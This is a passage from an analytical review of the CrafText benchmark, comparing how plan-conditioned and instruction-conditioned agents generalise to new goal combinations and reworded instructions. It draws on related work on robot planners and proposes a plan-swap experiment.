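The best evidence for better generalisation comes from a longer run, also on Medium tasks. (Volovikova and colleagues called these Easy tasks in the preprint, but the results include conditional tasks, which the Easy set doesn't have.) After 60 hours, PPO-T and PPO-T+ had about the same training score, 0.47, but on new combinations PPO-T+ scored 0.28 and PPO-T scored 0.23. Because the training scores were so close, a difference in overall skill can't easily explain the gap.

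PPO-T's training score was 0.07 higher than in the 48-hour results, but its score on new combinations was only 0.01 higher. The plan seems to speed up learning at first, and PPO-T seems to catch up later on familiar goals without improving much on new ones.

How strong this evidence is depends on how much scores vary between training runs, which Volovikova and colleagues don't report with their main results. Testing in 50 worlds measures a particular trained agent quite precisely. Even with only 100 instructions, that would be 5,000 episodes, giving a standard error of about 0.006 if the episodes were independent. But PPO-T might score several hundredths higher or lower if it were trained again from a different random start. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 60-hour agents were newly trained, which would make that result a small replication, or were the same agents after 12 more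 hours, which would add much less evidence.

### What a plan does that nothing else does

FiLM uses no plan and makes no calls to GPT-4, but it scored 0.26 on new combinations, only 0.02 less than PPO-T+. It scored 0.04 more than PPO-T by changing how the text enters the network, while PPO-T+ gained 0.06 by changing the text itself. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that combining text and image flexibly helps FiLM with unfamiliar arrangements of objects, and it did outscore PPO-T+ on new building tasks.

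So at least part of the benefit on new combinations can be achieved without plans. An obvious next experiment would be to give FiLM the plans, which CrafText doesn't do. If the two gains added up, the combined agent would score about 0.32. If it stayed near 0.28, the plan and the better network would probably be fixing the same problem.

It also lacks an agent that receives no text, which matters most for achievements. Many of these goals are steps in the same sequence: collect wood, place a table, make a pickaxe, mine stone. An agent that ignored the instruction and followed this sequence in every episode would complete many of them, including combinations it had never practised. The small rewards for the game's own achievements encourage this behaviour.

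Volovikova and colleagues raise the problem themselves in their work on SuperIgor, where they count an instruction as completed only if the agent triggers no unrelated achievements. The original CrafText scores have no such rule. Some of PPO-T+'s lead on achievements could therefore come from a better routine that the plans helped it learn, rather than from responding better to each new instruction. Testing an agent that receives no text would show how well a routine alone can score.

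### Language models acting alone

GPT-4 can already write the plan. To see whether a language model could also choose the actions, making the trained policy unnecessary, Volovikova and colleagues tested three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters: QwQ-32B, a Mistral model and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The models had no training in the game. At each step they received a written description of the scene, with the coordinates of objects and creatures, and chose an action.

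They attempted only achievement tasks. Their success rates were 0.15 to 0.21 on single achievements, 0.07 to 0.10 on combinations from the agents' training set, and 0.06 to 0.09 on new combinations. Policies trained in the game did several times better on new combinations. In the achievements column of the table, PPO-T scored 0.34, FiLM 0.38 and PPO-T+ 0.43.

These results also help address the earlier concern that the new goals might simply be harder than the training goals. Both sets are equally unfamiliar to a language model trained on neither, so any drop in its score between them should come from difficulty. The three language models lost about a fifth of their average score, while PPO-T and PPO-T+ lost almost two fifths on the same tasks and FiLM lost half. Novelty therefore seems to explain a good part of the drop for trained agents, though these fractions are rough because the scores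 are so close to zero.

In the SuperIgor experiments, Volovikova and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and the stricter scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.24 on single goals and 0.05 on combined ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.14 and 0.04, QwQ-32B 0.22 and 0.03, and Gemma-27B 0.06 and 0.02. The trained SuperIgor agent scored 0.56 and 0.23, but the combined goals came from its training set, so only the agent had practised them.

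Volovikova and colleagues read the sharp fall from single to combined goals as a sign that language models struggle to plan for several goals at once. The numbers don't require that explanation. If a model completes a single goal 24% of the time, and a combined task consists of two such goals with independent chances of success, it should complete both about

$$0.24^2\approx 0.06$$

of the time. Claude's actual score was 0.05. The same calculation predicts 0.05 for QwQ-32B, which scored 0.03, and 0.31 for the SuperIgor agent, which scored 0.23. Combined tasks can share steps or contain more than two goals, so this is only a rough check. Still, it suggests that the main weakness of these language models was in completing even one goal in a changing world, not in combining goals.

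Volovikova and colleagues found that performance was sensitive to the prompt and the description of the game, and they expect that better prompts and a richer description would improve the results considerably. Other models could also do much better, so these scores should not be treated as a limit on what language models can do. For the models tested, the comparison does support a division of labour, because they knew enough about the game to be useful but a trained policy was far better at acting in it.

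### Plans for language models that learn to act

Plans can also be tested when the language model is itself the policy and learns from reward. In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each of which writes a plan, acts, and revises the plan's remaining steps after each observation.

The researchers trained the models on four text-based tasks: household chores, questions about a simulated home, crafting Minecraft items, and the word game Wordle. They then tested the models on these tasks and on two that were not in training, a maze and BabyAI, in which the agent follows instructions in a grid world. For comparison, they trained the same models by reinforcement learning without plans.

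Averaged over three models, agents with plans scored 73.7 out of 100 on the four training tasks, against 68.9 without plans. On the two unfamiliar tasks, they scored 61.4 against 56.1. These leads of 4.8 and 5.3 points are close to the 0.05 and 0.06 in CrafText, and they raise the same doubt, because the lead is hardly larger on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used the models before any of this training and changed only the prompt. One prompt had the model make and update an overall plan, while the other used ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons about its next action and then takes it. On BabyAI and the maze, the average was 47.9 with the planning prompt and 43.8 with ReAct. Neither version had trained on the tasks, so faster learning can't explain the difference. Having a plan while acting seems to help by itself when a language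 model can already interpret its own plans.

However, adding plans to imitation learning didn't make it as effective as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues' models trained to imitate recorded solutions with plans averaged 53.0 on the two unfamiliar tasks, about three points below the models that learned by reinforcement without plans.

The main comparison in PilotRL also changes more than the plan. The agents with plans earned extra rewards for following their plans and for writing good ones, over three stages of training. The agents without plans earned rewards only for correct formatting and for the outcome. No single stage seems to explain the lead, since versions with one stage removed still scored between 58.3 and 59.0 on the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 56.1 for the agents without plans.

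The scoring is also a concern because another language model judged both whether each agent had completed its task and how efficiently, so an agent could gain points by taking a more direct route without completing more tasks. BabyAI and the maze are also different games rather than new combinations of goals the agents had practised. To interpret a new plan, these agents could use what they had learned from text before training began, whereas PPO-T+ has only a small policy and a frozen encoder.

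## Does the benefit survive when the same goal is reworded?

PPO-T+ leads on CrafText's new combinations, where both the goals and the sentences are new. To test the effect of wording alone, Volovikova and colleagues also gave the trained agents familiar goals in new sentences. PPO-T+ fell from 0.45 in training to 0.35, and PPO-T fell from 0.40 to 0.36, so the plans no longer gave PPO-T+ a lead on familiar goals.

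If GPT-4 had written the same plans for the reworded goals as for the original ones, PPO-T+ would have stayed at 0.45 and its lead over PPO-T would have grown from 0.05 to 0.09.

### Kilns, smelters and foundries

Each training goal comes with about six sentences, so the agents meet varied wording long before the test. The preprint by Volovikova and colleagues lists the sentences for one goal, putting a stone one block to the left of a furnace. Some of them are:

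| In training | In the rewording test |
|---|---|
| "Position a rock a unit to the west of the kiln." | "Put a stone block just left of the smelter." |
| "To the immediate left of the heating station, deposit a piece of rock." | "In relation to the foundry, ensure there's a stone … to the left of it." |
| "In the relentless dance of stone and fire, a single stone must …" | "In the shadowy realm of the searing furnace, thy charge is …" |

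The test sentences are new, but much of their language also appears in training. "Kiln" occurs in both sets, and every test sentence gives the direction as "left" or "west", which both occur in training. The ornate style also appears in training. "Smelter", "foundry" and "apparatus for smelting ore" don't occur in the training sentences for this goal, although they may occur in those for other goals.

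Some of the test sentences are also poor descriptions of the goal. In the one set in the "shadowy realm", the agent has to take a stone and "relocate it a block to the west", which could mean west of where the stone is now. The sentence then mentions both a kiln and a furnace, as if they were two objects. A planner that took this sentence literally would write a different but defensible plan.

Another rewording changes the goal itself. Volovikova and colleagues illustrate the test by rewording "to the left of a furnace" as "one block north of it". This may only be a mistake in the paper's description, because the test sentences they list for this goal all keep the direction. But if the dataset contains such errors, an agent that understood the sentence perfectly would fail, because the checker would still require a stone on the left.

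Wording can matter a great deal even when the skill is simple. For the goal of placing two crafting tables in a line, Volovikova and colleagues give one agent's success rate on three sentences. The first is "Make a line of 2 blocks using table", and the other two change its main words:

| Verb | Shape | Name for the table | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| make | line | table | 0.85 |
| construct | row | crafting station | 0.46 |
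| arrange | sequence | crafting platform | 0.33 |

The agent can clearly place two tables, so its lower scores on the other sentences must come from the wording. If each score comes from about 50 episodes, as in the main test, the gap between 0.46 and 0.33 could be chance, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.46 is too large for that. The verb, the shape and the name of the table all change together, so the example doesn't show which change lowers the score. Volovikova and colleagues don't name the agent or say whether it had trained on any of these sentences.

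In the same analysis of failures, success averaged 0.37 on tasks without paraphrases and 0.28 on paraphrased ones, such as those that replace an object's usual name with a synonym. So the three table sentences are an extreme case of a general pattern.

### The lead disappears

The table gives each agent's success rate on the training sentences and then on the reworded ones.

| Agent | Conditional | Building | Localization | Achievements | All tasks |
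|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T (instruction) | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| PPO-T+ (plan) | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.48 | 0.45 → 0.35 |
| FiLM (instruction) | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.76 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.35 |
| Dynalang (instruction) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.05 |

When goals are reworded, the agent with plans loses its advantage, but the totals don't show that plans make it worse. PPO-T+ scores higher than PPO-T on the original goals and about the same on the reworded ones, at 0.35 against 0.36. That difference is too small to show harm. Because of rounding, the true gap could be anything from almost zero to 0.02, and even with 5,000 episodes per agent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.01, before counting any variation between training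 runs. The results also differ by task type. With reworded goals, PPO-T+ is ahead on conditional and building tasks, by 0.04 each, and behind on localization and achievements.

The difference between the two drops in score, 0.10 for PPO-T+ and 0.04 for PPO-T, is more reliable. Each method's two scores come from the same trained network, so a lucky training run should raise both, and subtracting one from the other should remove most of that effect. It doesn't remove all of the luck, because two runs of the same method could also differ in how sensitive they are to wording.

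The lead that PPO-T+ lost was not very secure even with the original wording, because PPO-T caught up on familiar goals after 60 hours of training.

### Most of the loss is in achievements

When the goals are reworded, PPO-T+ loses 0.22 on achievements, 0.07 on building, 0.01 on conditional tasks and nothing on localization. Its overall drop therefore comes mostly from achievements, the only category where the plan had given it a large lead in training. On conditional tasks and localization, PPO-T+ loses about as much as PPO-T. On building, the two start almost level, and PPO-T loses more, at 0.12.

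FiLM doesn't use a plan, yet it loses 0.23 on achievements, slightly more than PPO-T+. It also loses the most on building, 0.18. So a loss of this size can occur without a planner.

Volovikova and colleagues write that PPO-T+ "suffers the most from paraphrasing, with a drop of 0.10", but in their totals Dynalang also drops by 0.10. Because Dynalang starts much lower, it loses two thirds of its success, compared with a little over a fifth for PPO-T+.

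Dynalang's total of 0.05 on the reworded goals is hard to reconcile with the other reported scores, so at least one of these numbers is probably a mistake. Three of Dynalang's four category scores are 0.09 or higher, and the fourth, for conditional tasks, is zero. The total could be as low as 0.05 only if conditional tasks made up at least 44% of the test. PPO-T could then score at most 0.33 overall, but its reported total is 0.36.

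FiLM's training total also fits badly with its category scores. One possible mix of tasks, 44% achievements, 32% localization, 13% building and 11% conditional, reproduces the totals of both PPO-T and PPO-T+, in training and after rewording. With this mix, Dynalang would fall from 0.14 to 0.10 and FiLM from 0.48 to 0.37, a slightly larger drop than PPO-T+'s. Volovikova and colleagues don't give the actual weights, so this is only a consistency check. Still, the claim that PPO-T+ drops most after rewording depends on totals that don't all agree with the rest of the table.

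### Changed plans or a close fit?

Volovikova and colleagues suggest that rewording the instructions may give PPO-T+ plans that differ greatly from those used in training. The policy then has to act on unfamiliar text, much as an instruction-conditioned agent does.

Part of this explanation must be right. Volovikova and colleagues confirm in their work on SuperIgor that PPO-T+ receives the plan instead of the instruction, so rewording the instruction can affect its policy only by changing the plan. By the bound from the start of this report, rewording has to change at least a tenth of the plans to lower the success rate by 0.10, and on achievements at least 22% of them. The real shares are probably much higher, because these minimums assume that every changed plan turns certain success into certain failure.

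But this doesn't show that planning makes an agent more sensitive to rewording, because the agents that fit their training text most closely may lose the most performance when that text changes. Over a billion training steps, an agent receives the same few sentences for each goal many times. It can learn a general response to any sentence about stone pickaxes, or a separate response to each of the six embeddings it receives. Both raise the training score, but only the general response also works for a seventh sentence.

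The agents with higher achievement scores in training lost more when the goals were reworded. PPO-T scored 0.55 in training and lost 0.05, PPO-T+ scored 0.70 and lost 0.22, and FiLM scored 0.76 and lost 0.23. After rewording, all three were within 0.05 of one another. PPO-T+ and FiLM seem to have gained most of their lead over PPO-T from familiarity with the training text, whether that text was a plan or an instruction.

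For PPO-T+, the two explanations can both be true. GPT-4 writes a different plan when the goal is reworded, and the policy fits its training plans too closely to cope with the difference. The explanations differ on what would happen without the planner. An instruction-conditioned agent with the same training score should lose much less if planning is the main problem, but about as much if overfitting is, as FiLM did on achievements.

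The evidence from building is mixed. FiLM had the highest training score and the largest loss, as the close-fit explanation predicts. But PPO-T and PPO-T+ had nearly equal training scores, and the agent without plans lost more, which neither explanation predicts. There are only three comparable agents, and one has a different network, so a pattern like the one in achievements could also be a coincidence.

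The 60-hour run could have distinguished between the explanations, but Volovikova and colleagues report only its training and new-combination scores, not scores on reworded goals. PPO-T and PPO-T+ both scored about 0.47 in training in that run. If they had again lost 0.04 and 0.10 on reworded goals, they would have scored about 0.43 and 0.37, which would be real evidence that plans do harm. If PPO-T had lost more than before because it now fitted its sentences more closely, the two scores would have stayed close.

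A small loss doesn't necessarily mean that an agent understands language well, either. An agent that ignored its instructions and followed the same routine in every episode would lose nothing when they were reworded. PPO-T's loss of only 0.05 on achievements could mean that it learned what the sentences mean, or that it relied on them less than PPO-T+ relied on its plans. The steady localization scores are ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that places blocks next to other blocks in most episodes will sometimes produce the right arrangement without understanding the instruction. Testing an agent without text, which CrafText doesn't do, would show how much of the robustness comes from such routines.

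### Unfamiliar words in the new-combination test

The new combinations are also worded in varied ways. In the goal of placing a furnace four blocks above a stone, for example, "furnace" is replaced with "kiln", "smelter", "forge", "blast furnace" and "heating chamber". PPO-T+ still has the best score here, which is odd if unfamiliar words hurt it so much on familiar goals.

The training score is a poor baseline for this test because it includes whatever the agents gained from knowing the exact text, which they can't use on a new goal. The score on reworded versions of the same goals excludes that gain. Compared with that score, when the goals are new as well as reworded, PPO-T falls from 0.36 to 0.22 (keeping 61% of its score), FiLM from 0.35 to 0.26 (74%), and PPO-T+ from 0.35 to 0.28 (80%).

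This also helps explain the surprising result on achievements, where PPO-T+ kept no larger a share of its training score on new combinations than PPO-T did. From the rewording test to the new-combination test, PPO-T+'s score falls only from 0.48 to 0.43, while PPO-T's falls from 0.50 to 0.34. PPO-T+ seems to lose more than PPO-T from unfamiliar wording but less from unfamiliar goals, and the two differences roughly cancel out when new-combination scores are compared with training scores.

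The calculation assumes that new wording hurts an agent's performance about as much in one test as in the other, which nobody has checked. The new goals could also be easier or harder than the old ones, although this would affect both agents. With those reservations, the rewording results strengthen the case that plans help with new combinations, because without these results the unfamiliar sentences hide some of the plan's benefit.

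### Wordings from a single source

GPT-4 wrote both the training and test sentences, so the rewording test measures how well an agent handles more sentences from the source it was trained on.

An experiment in *CrafterDojo* (2025) suggests that a model can do well on new paraphrases from a familiar source and still have room to improve on other descriptions of the same scene. C-CLIP, a model that matches scenes from Crafter with captions, was trained with different numbers of model-written paraphrases per caption. Its performance on paraphrases held back from training stopped improving after a modest number, but it kept improving for longer on ten new captions that didn't follow the rules behind the training captions, before levelling off there too. The final version used 40 variants per caption. C-CLIP doesn't play the game, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent.

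Instructions written by people could be harder or easier for the CrafText agents than the reworded test sentences. People make typing errors, leave things out and refer to objects in ways GPT-4 might not think of. But hardly anyone would call a furnace an "apparatus for smelting ore" or address a game character as "thee", so the agents might do better on people's plain requests than on the more ornate test sentences. The average over all reworded sentences can't show whether they would, because it combines simple noun changes with sentences that even a careful reader could misunderstand.

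The lack of repeated training runs is a larger problem for the comparison between agents. Without them, we can't tell whether a second PPO-T+ would also fall by 0.10, or by 0.05. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a paper on robots, reports its results more carefully. It gives 95% intervals for changes in success, and compares training on varied instructions with a matched control trained only on the original ones. In one comparison over 250 paired episodes, an apparent gain of 2.0 percentage points had an interval from −4.0 to 8.0. Such intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing, which is smaller in CrafText because it uses far more episodes.

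In the published version of the benchmark paper, but not in the preprint, Volovikova and colleagues caution that unfamiliar formulations remain difficult unless plans can adapt to the agent's behaviour. They propose adjusting the plans by fine-tuning with feedback from the game. No agent in the CrafText experiment does this, so the remedy is still a hypothesis, and FiLM's losses show that rewording can cause similar trouble for an agent that doesn't use plans. The idea is still reasonable for PPO-T+, because rewording affects that agent only through the plan. A planner that learned to write plans its policy can follow could in principle remove the loss entirely. Asking GPT-4 for a new plan during the episode probably wouldn't, because the new plan could be just as unfamiliar to the policy.

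## How does rewording change a plan, and what does the changed plan do to the agent?

Rewording lowered PPO-T+'s success rate on familiar CrafText goals from 0.45 to 0.35, and it could do so only by changing GPT-4's plans. GPT-4 may have written wrong plans, or good plans in a form the policy couldn't use. Volovikova and colleagues don't report a comparison of the plans, so it isn't clear which happened. Two recent papers study robot systems that also pair a planner with a policy, and each covers one half of the problem.

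### Five ways a plan can change

Suppose the instruction "make a wood pickaxe and drink some water" usually leads to the plan "collect wood, place table, make wood pickaxe, drink water". After a change of wording, the new plan could differ from the old one in five ways:

| Change | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A wrong object | collect wood, place table, make wood **sword**, drink water |
| A missing prerequisite | collect wood, make wood pickaxe, drink water |
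| Another order | drink water, collect wood, place table, make wood pickaxe |
| Finer or coarser steps | find tree, chop tree, place table, make wood pickaxe, find lake, drink water |
| The same steps in other words | chop trees for wood, set up crafting table, craft wooden pickaxe, drink from lake |

If the planner names the wrong object or leaves out a prerequisite, the error is the planner's, and a policy that follows the plan exactly will fail. Expressing the same steps in different words does no harm unless the policy is sensitive to wording. PPO-T+'s policy may well be, because it uses an embedding of the plan's text.

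Whether the order of a plan's steps matters depends on the goal. Drinking first makes no difference in the example, but swapping the steps would be an error if the goal were "Craft a sword after gathering two stones."

The effect of making a plan's steps finer or coarser depends on the policy. IGOR's policy can work from a single subtask such as Make Iron Sword because it learned the earlier steps through practice. For a policy that needs a separate step for the table, a plan without that step is missing a prerequisite. PPO-T+ falls between these two because the five-step limit already forces its policy to fill gaps in the plans for longer tasks. An incomplete plan of a familiar kind may therefore work better for PPO-T+ than a complete plan that divides the task in an unusual way.

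Breaking a step into parts helps distinguish new words from a wrong object. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) describes a robot instruction by its action, object, relation, target and attribute. A paraphrase keeps all five, and changing any one creates a different task. By this standard, "put rock left of kiln" is the same step as "place stone left of furnace", but "place stone left of table" isn't. The method works on one step at a time, so it wouldn't detect missing steps or steps in the wrong order.

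Planners make more mistakes when an instruction refers to things indirectly. In *REI-Bench* (2025), a planner built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed 57.7% of household tasks when the instructions named objects explicitly. The tested planners' success rates fell steadily as more of the references became implicit. GPT-4 is a stronger model, so it probably interprets phrases like CrafText's "apparatus for smelting ore" more accurately, but some of the ornate sentences could still make it choose the wrong object.

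### The same chores in three wordings

In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how two planners for household robots respond to rewording. The planner in their own system, MobiAgent, picks each step from a fixed catalogue of skills, such as "move to", "pick up" and "place in", and fills in the objects. RoboClaw's planner writes its steps freely. Both planners used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and started from the same camera image. They received four chores in three wordings each, and the table gives the number of steps in each plan.

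| Chore | RoboClaw (free text) | MobiAgent (fixed skills) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Throw away three soda cans | 6, 12, 3 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Stack two storage boxes in the garage | 4, 2, 2 | 10, 9, 10 |
| Fetch two bottles of beer | 5, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 10 |

The spread for a chore is its largest step count minus its smallest. It averages 3.25 steps for RoboClaw and 1.00 for MobiAgent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fixed catalogue makes plans more robust to rewording.

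The soda cans account for the whole difference between the two averages. Without them, the mean spread is 1.33 steps for both planners. RoboClaw's three plans for the cans would all put every can in the bin, and they differ only in how finely they divide the task. The 3-step plan has one step per can, the 6-step plan separates picking up a can from throwing it away, and the 12-step plan also separates the walking. This difference would matter only to a policy that expects steps of a certain size.

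A plan can have worse problems even when its step count differs much less. MobiAgent's 9-step plan for the boxes has the robot pick up the second box before putting down the first. But Liu and colleagues explain that a box is too large for one gripper and needs both arms, so the robot probably can't carry out this plan. The plan also breaks the rule in the planner's prompt that the robot must put down one object before picking up another.

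MobiAgent's plans are usually consistent, but they differ on the beer task, where the 10-step plan may be the best. The two 7-step plans mention picking up only one bottle, although the instruction requires two. In the 10-step plan, the robot makes a separate trip for each bottle, which Liu and colleagues call redundant. The shorter plans may mean that the robot should take both bottles at once, since the training demonstrations include a step that picks up "beer bottles" in the plural, but read literally they are incomplete.

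These mistakes may not matter much to MobiAgent, because the robot carries out only the first step of a plan before the planner looks at the scene again and writes a new one. PPO-T+ keeps the same plan for the whole episode, so a mistaken plan is never replaced.

Free-text plans can also leave out steps. None of RoboClaw's plans for the boxes mentions the door that MobiAgent's robot opens on the way to the garage. A policy that opens doors as part of carrying a box wouldn't need that step, but another policy might stop at the door.

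The wording of MobiAgent's steps also changes, even when the number of steps doesn't. The catalogue fixes the verbs, but the names of objects come from the instruction, so "trash can" becomes "kitchen bin" and "fridge" becomes "refrigerator". The three plans for the cans all differ in wording, as do the three for the beer. MobiAgent's policies start from a large pretrained model that was probably trained on all these words. A small policy behind a frozen encoder, like the one in PPO-T+, could respond quite differently to the three plans for the cans, even though they have the same number of steps.

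It's also unclear how much of MobiAgent's consistency comes from the catalogue. In all three plans for the cans, the robot picks up the bin, takes it to the cans and puts it down at the end, although none of the instructions includes moving the bin. The demonstrations used to train the robot's skills follow the same unusual sequence. Liu and colleagues describe the planner's prompt as free of task-specific information, so the match could be a coincidence. But if the demonstrated sequence influenced the planner some other way, that would also help explain why it wrote 12 steps each time.

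Liu and colleagues report only one plan for each wording. Language models usually sample their output, so a planner can write different plans for the same sentence. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) measured this variation by running planners ten times on each of ten household tasks in a text-based simulator. Success, the amount of text and the number of actions could all vary between runs. One small model was very consistent, but only because it failed 97% of the time. Without repeated plans for the original wording, we can't tell how much of RoboClaw's range from 3 to 12 steps comes from the wording and how much from chance.

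The test shows that a strong language model can write plans that differ in step size, order and completeness for instructions that mean the same thing. However, it doesn't include success rates for the reworded instructions, and Liu and colleagues were comparing their own planner with a competitor's.

### The same steps in new words

*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) tests how a policy responds when the steps it receives are reworded but the goal stays the same. The tasks take place in RoboCasa 365, a simulated kitchen, and each needs two to four steps, such as opening a cabinet and moving fruit into a bowl.

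At the start of each episode, a language model (Anthropic's Fable 5 or Opus 5, or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) writes the full plan from the goal and camera images. In the reworded condition, Fable 5 then rewrites each plan in a way meant to preserve the goal. For example, a step that only tells the robot to open a cabinet becomes "Grasp the cabinet door handles and swing the doors open." The policy receives one step at a time, and another model monitors the camera images to decide when to move to the next.

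Kim and colleagues tested four versions of the policy, all trained on human demonstrations. The basic version learned from one description per subtask. The other three learned from descriptions at several levels of detail, in several phrasings, or both. The table gives success rates with the original steps and with the reworded ones.

| Descriptions in training | Fable 5 plans | Opus 5 plans | Gemini 3.1 Pro plans |
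|---|---|---|---|
| One per subtask | 0.392 → 0.350 | 0.346 → 0.333 | 0.325 → 0.329 |
| Several levels of detail | 0.446 → 0.400 | 0.413 → 0.408 | 0.400 → 0.388 |
| Several phrasings | 0.417 → 0.408 | 0.371 → 0.363 | 0.350 → 0.350 |
| Both | 0.492 → 0.483 | 0.488 → 0.471 | 0.467 → 0.454 |

When the goals were reworded, the basic policy's success fell by 0.042 with Fable 5's plans and by 0.013 with Opus 5's, and did not fall with Gemini's. Averaged over the three planners, it fell by about 0.017, or 5%. In CrafText, PPO-T+ lost 22% of its success.

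All of these numbers come from a single seed, meaning one training run of each policy and one set of test episodes. With 240 episodes per condition, the loss of 0.042 is only ten episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.044, as large as the loss. The true error is probably smaller because the episodes share their starting conditions. But when Kim and colleagues retested the original steps with a second seed, the basic policy scored 0.371 instead of 0.392, so a difference of about 0.02 can arise without any rewording.

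The pattern across the rows is a little more convincing than any single number. The two largest losses, 0.042 and 0.046, both occurred in policies trained on one phrasing per description. Policies trained on several phrasings never lost more than 0.017. We would expect this if unfamiliar wording caused the losses.

The new steps differ in more than wording. For example, "Grasp the cabinet door handles" specifies how to open the cabinet, which the original step doesn't. The extra detail could help or hinder a policy, depending on whether the policy can use it, so the experiment tests new wording and finer instructions together.

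Changing the planner had a larger effect than rewording the steps. The basic policy scored 0.067 lower with Gemini's original plans than with Fable 5's. Kim and colleagues note that this difference could come from the wording, content or order of the steps. The number of steps explains little, since Opus 5 matched the reference plans' step count in 29 of 30 scenes and Fable 5 in 27, yet the basic policy did better with Fable 5's plans.

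These small losses may not carry over to PPO-T+. The robot policies start from a pretrained model that already connects language with images and actions, but PPO-T+ does not. PPO-T+ also receives the whole plan as one embedding, so rewording a single step changes its entire text input.

In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, scores fell sharply when the new wording was harder to act on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directed a robot arm that placed letter cubes on a six-by-six crossword board. The robot earned 2 points for each cube in the right cell and 2 for each valid word. When GPT-6 Astra could name cells, as in "put the cube on 1A", the average score over five games was 14.4. When it had to describe the place instead, as in "put the cube to the left of the B cube", the average fell to 2.8, and the score dropped in every game. With a policy trained on more varied descriptions, the average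 fell from 15.6 to 5.6.

Part of this loss comes from unclear instructions. Kim and colleagues note that the descriptions sometimes left the intended cell ambiguous. A reworded step can therefore be harder for the policy to carry out. The same could happen in CrafText if GPT-4 turns one sentence into "place stone near furnace" and another into "place stone left of furnace".

Specialised training may also make a policy more sensitive to wording. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* compared three robot policies that worked under the same kind of planner. The worst performer was a small policy given extra training on demonstrations from the simulator used in the test. The suggested reason is that this training made the policy worse at following slight rephrasings of an instruction. The experiment didn't test rephrasings directly, so this is only a plausible explanation, though it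 fits the idea that PPO-T+ learned its training plans too closely.

### How many plans would have to change?

A simple formula shows what CrafText's success rates can tell us about the two halves. Let $q$ be the share of plans that become unfamiliar to the policy when the instructions are reworded. Then

$$s_{\text{reworded}}=(1-q)\,s_{\text{familiar}}+q\,s_{\text{unfamiliar}},$$

where each $s$ is a success rate. For PPO-T+, $s_{\text{reworded}}$ is 0.35, and we can use its training score of 0.45 for $s_{\text{familiar}}$. That gives

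$$q=\frac{0.45-0.35}{0.45-s_{\text{unfamiliar}}}.$$

Nobody has measured the agent's success on unfamiliar plans, so we have to assume a value:

| Assumed success on unfamiliar plans | Share of plans that become unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 |

Rewording could have made about a fifth of the plans useless or every plan slightly less effective. Either would produce the same success rates.

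The smallest value here, 0.22, is higher than the earlier minimum of 0.1 because the formula assumes that the affected goals are of average difficulty. That assumption is more realistic but could be wrong.

Success on achievements fell from 0.70 to 0.48, so the same assumptions of 0.10 and 0.20 give shares of 0.37 and 0.44. Success on localization stayed at 0.30. Either GPT-4 translated words such as "smelter" and "foundry" back into familiar plans, as its prompt requires, or the policy did equally well with unfamiliar plans, perhaps because it relied on a routine.

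Even if we knew $q$, we still wouldn't know whether to blame the planner or the policy. Unfamiliar plans can be correct or wrong. If $w$ is the share of them that are wrong, then

$$s_{\text{unfamiliar}}=(1-w)\,s_{\text{correct}}+w\,s_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose 40% of the plans become unfamiliar and the agent succeeds on 20% of those. There are two possible explanations, and PPO-T+ would score 0.35 under either. Half of the unfamiliar plans might be wrong and always fail, while the agent succeeds on 40% of the correct ones. The policy would then handle new words almost as well as old ones, and GPT-4's errors would cause most of the damage. Alternatively, all of the unfamiliar plans might be correct, but the agent succeeds on only 20% of them because of their wording. The first case would require a more accurate planner, and the second would require broader policy training or a closed subtask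 vocabulary.

The second case seems somewhat more likely for simple goals, since RoboClaw's plans varied mostly in phrasing and step size. But GPT-4 is older than GPT-5.4 and plans without seeing the map, and some CrafText instructions are much stranger than anything in the MobiAgent test.

### A test that could separate them

A plan-swap test would keep the trained PPO-T+ policy fixed and change only the plans it receives. It would need these steps:

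1. Have GPT-4 write several new plans for each original instruction and several for each rewording.
2. Have someone judge whether each plan would achieve the goal, without seeing which wording it came from.
3. For each correct plan from a rewording, make a second version with the same steps in the same order, using only phrases from the training plans.
4. Run the policy with each set of plans in the same worlds.

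The new plans for the original instructions are a control. If the agent scores 0.35 with these as well, sampling new plans is enough to cause the loss, and rewording has little to do with it. If the agent keeps its 0.45, we can compare the other sets:

| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| Correct and wrong plans from rewordings | The planner's errors |
| The same correct plans in new and old words | The policy's sensitivity to wording |
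| Correct plans in old words and the saved training plans | A different order or step size |

GPT-4 may make more errors on goals that are hard for the policy anyway, so lower success with wrong plans may partly reflect harder goals. Comparing correct and wrong plans for the same goal would avoid this problem. Some agents will also succeed with a wrong plan, because CrafText checks only whether the agent reached the goal, and the policy may have learned to do a missing step by itself.

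An automatic similarity score isn't good enough for judging the plans. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* screened rewordings of robot instructions with a language model that checked their meaning and a second filter that removed any with a cosine similarity to the original below 0.55. The language model accounted for 115 of the 118 rejections. One rejected rewording replaced careful placing with "drop", yet its similarity to the original was 0.93. Accepted rewordings in the most varied set averaged 0.81, so a cutoff high enough to exclude the "drop" rewording would also have removed many good sentences.

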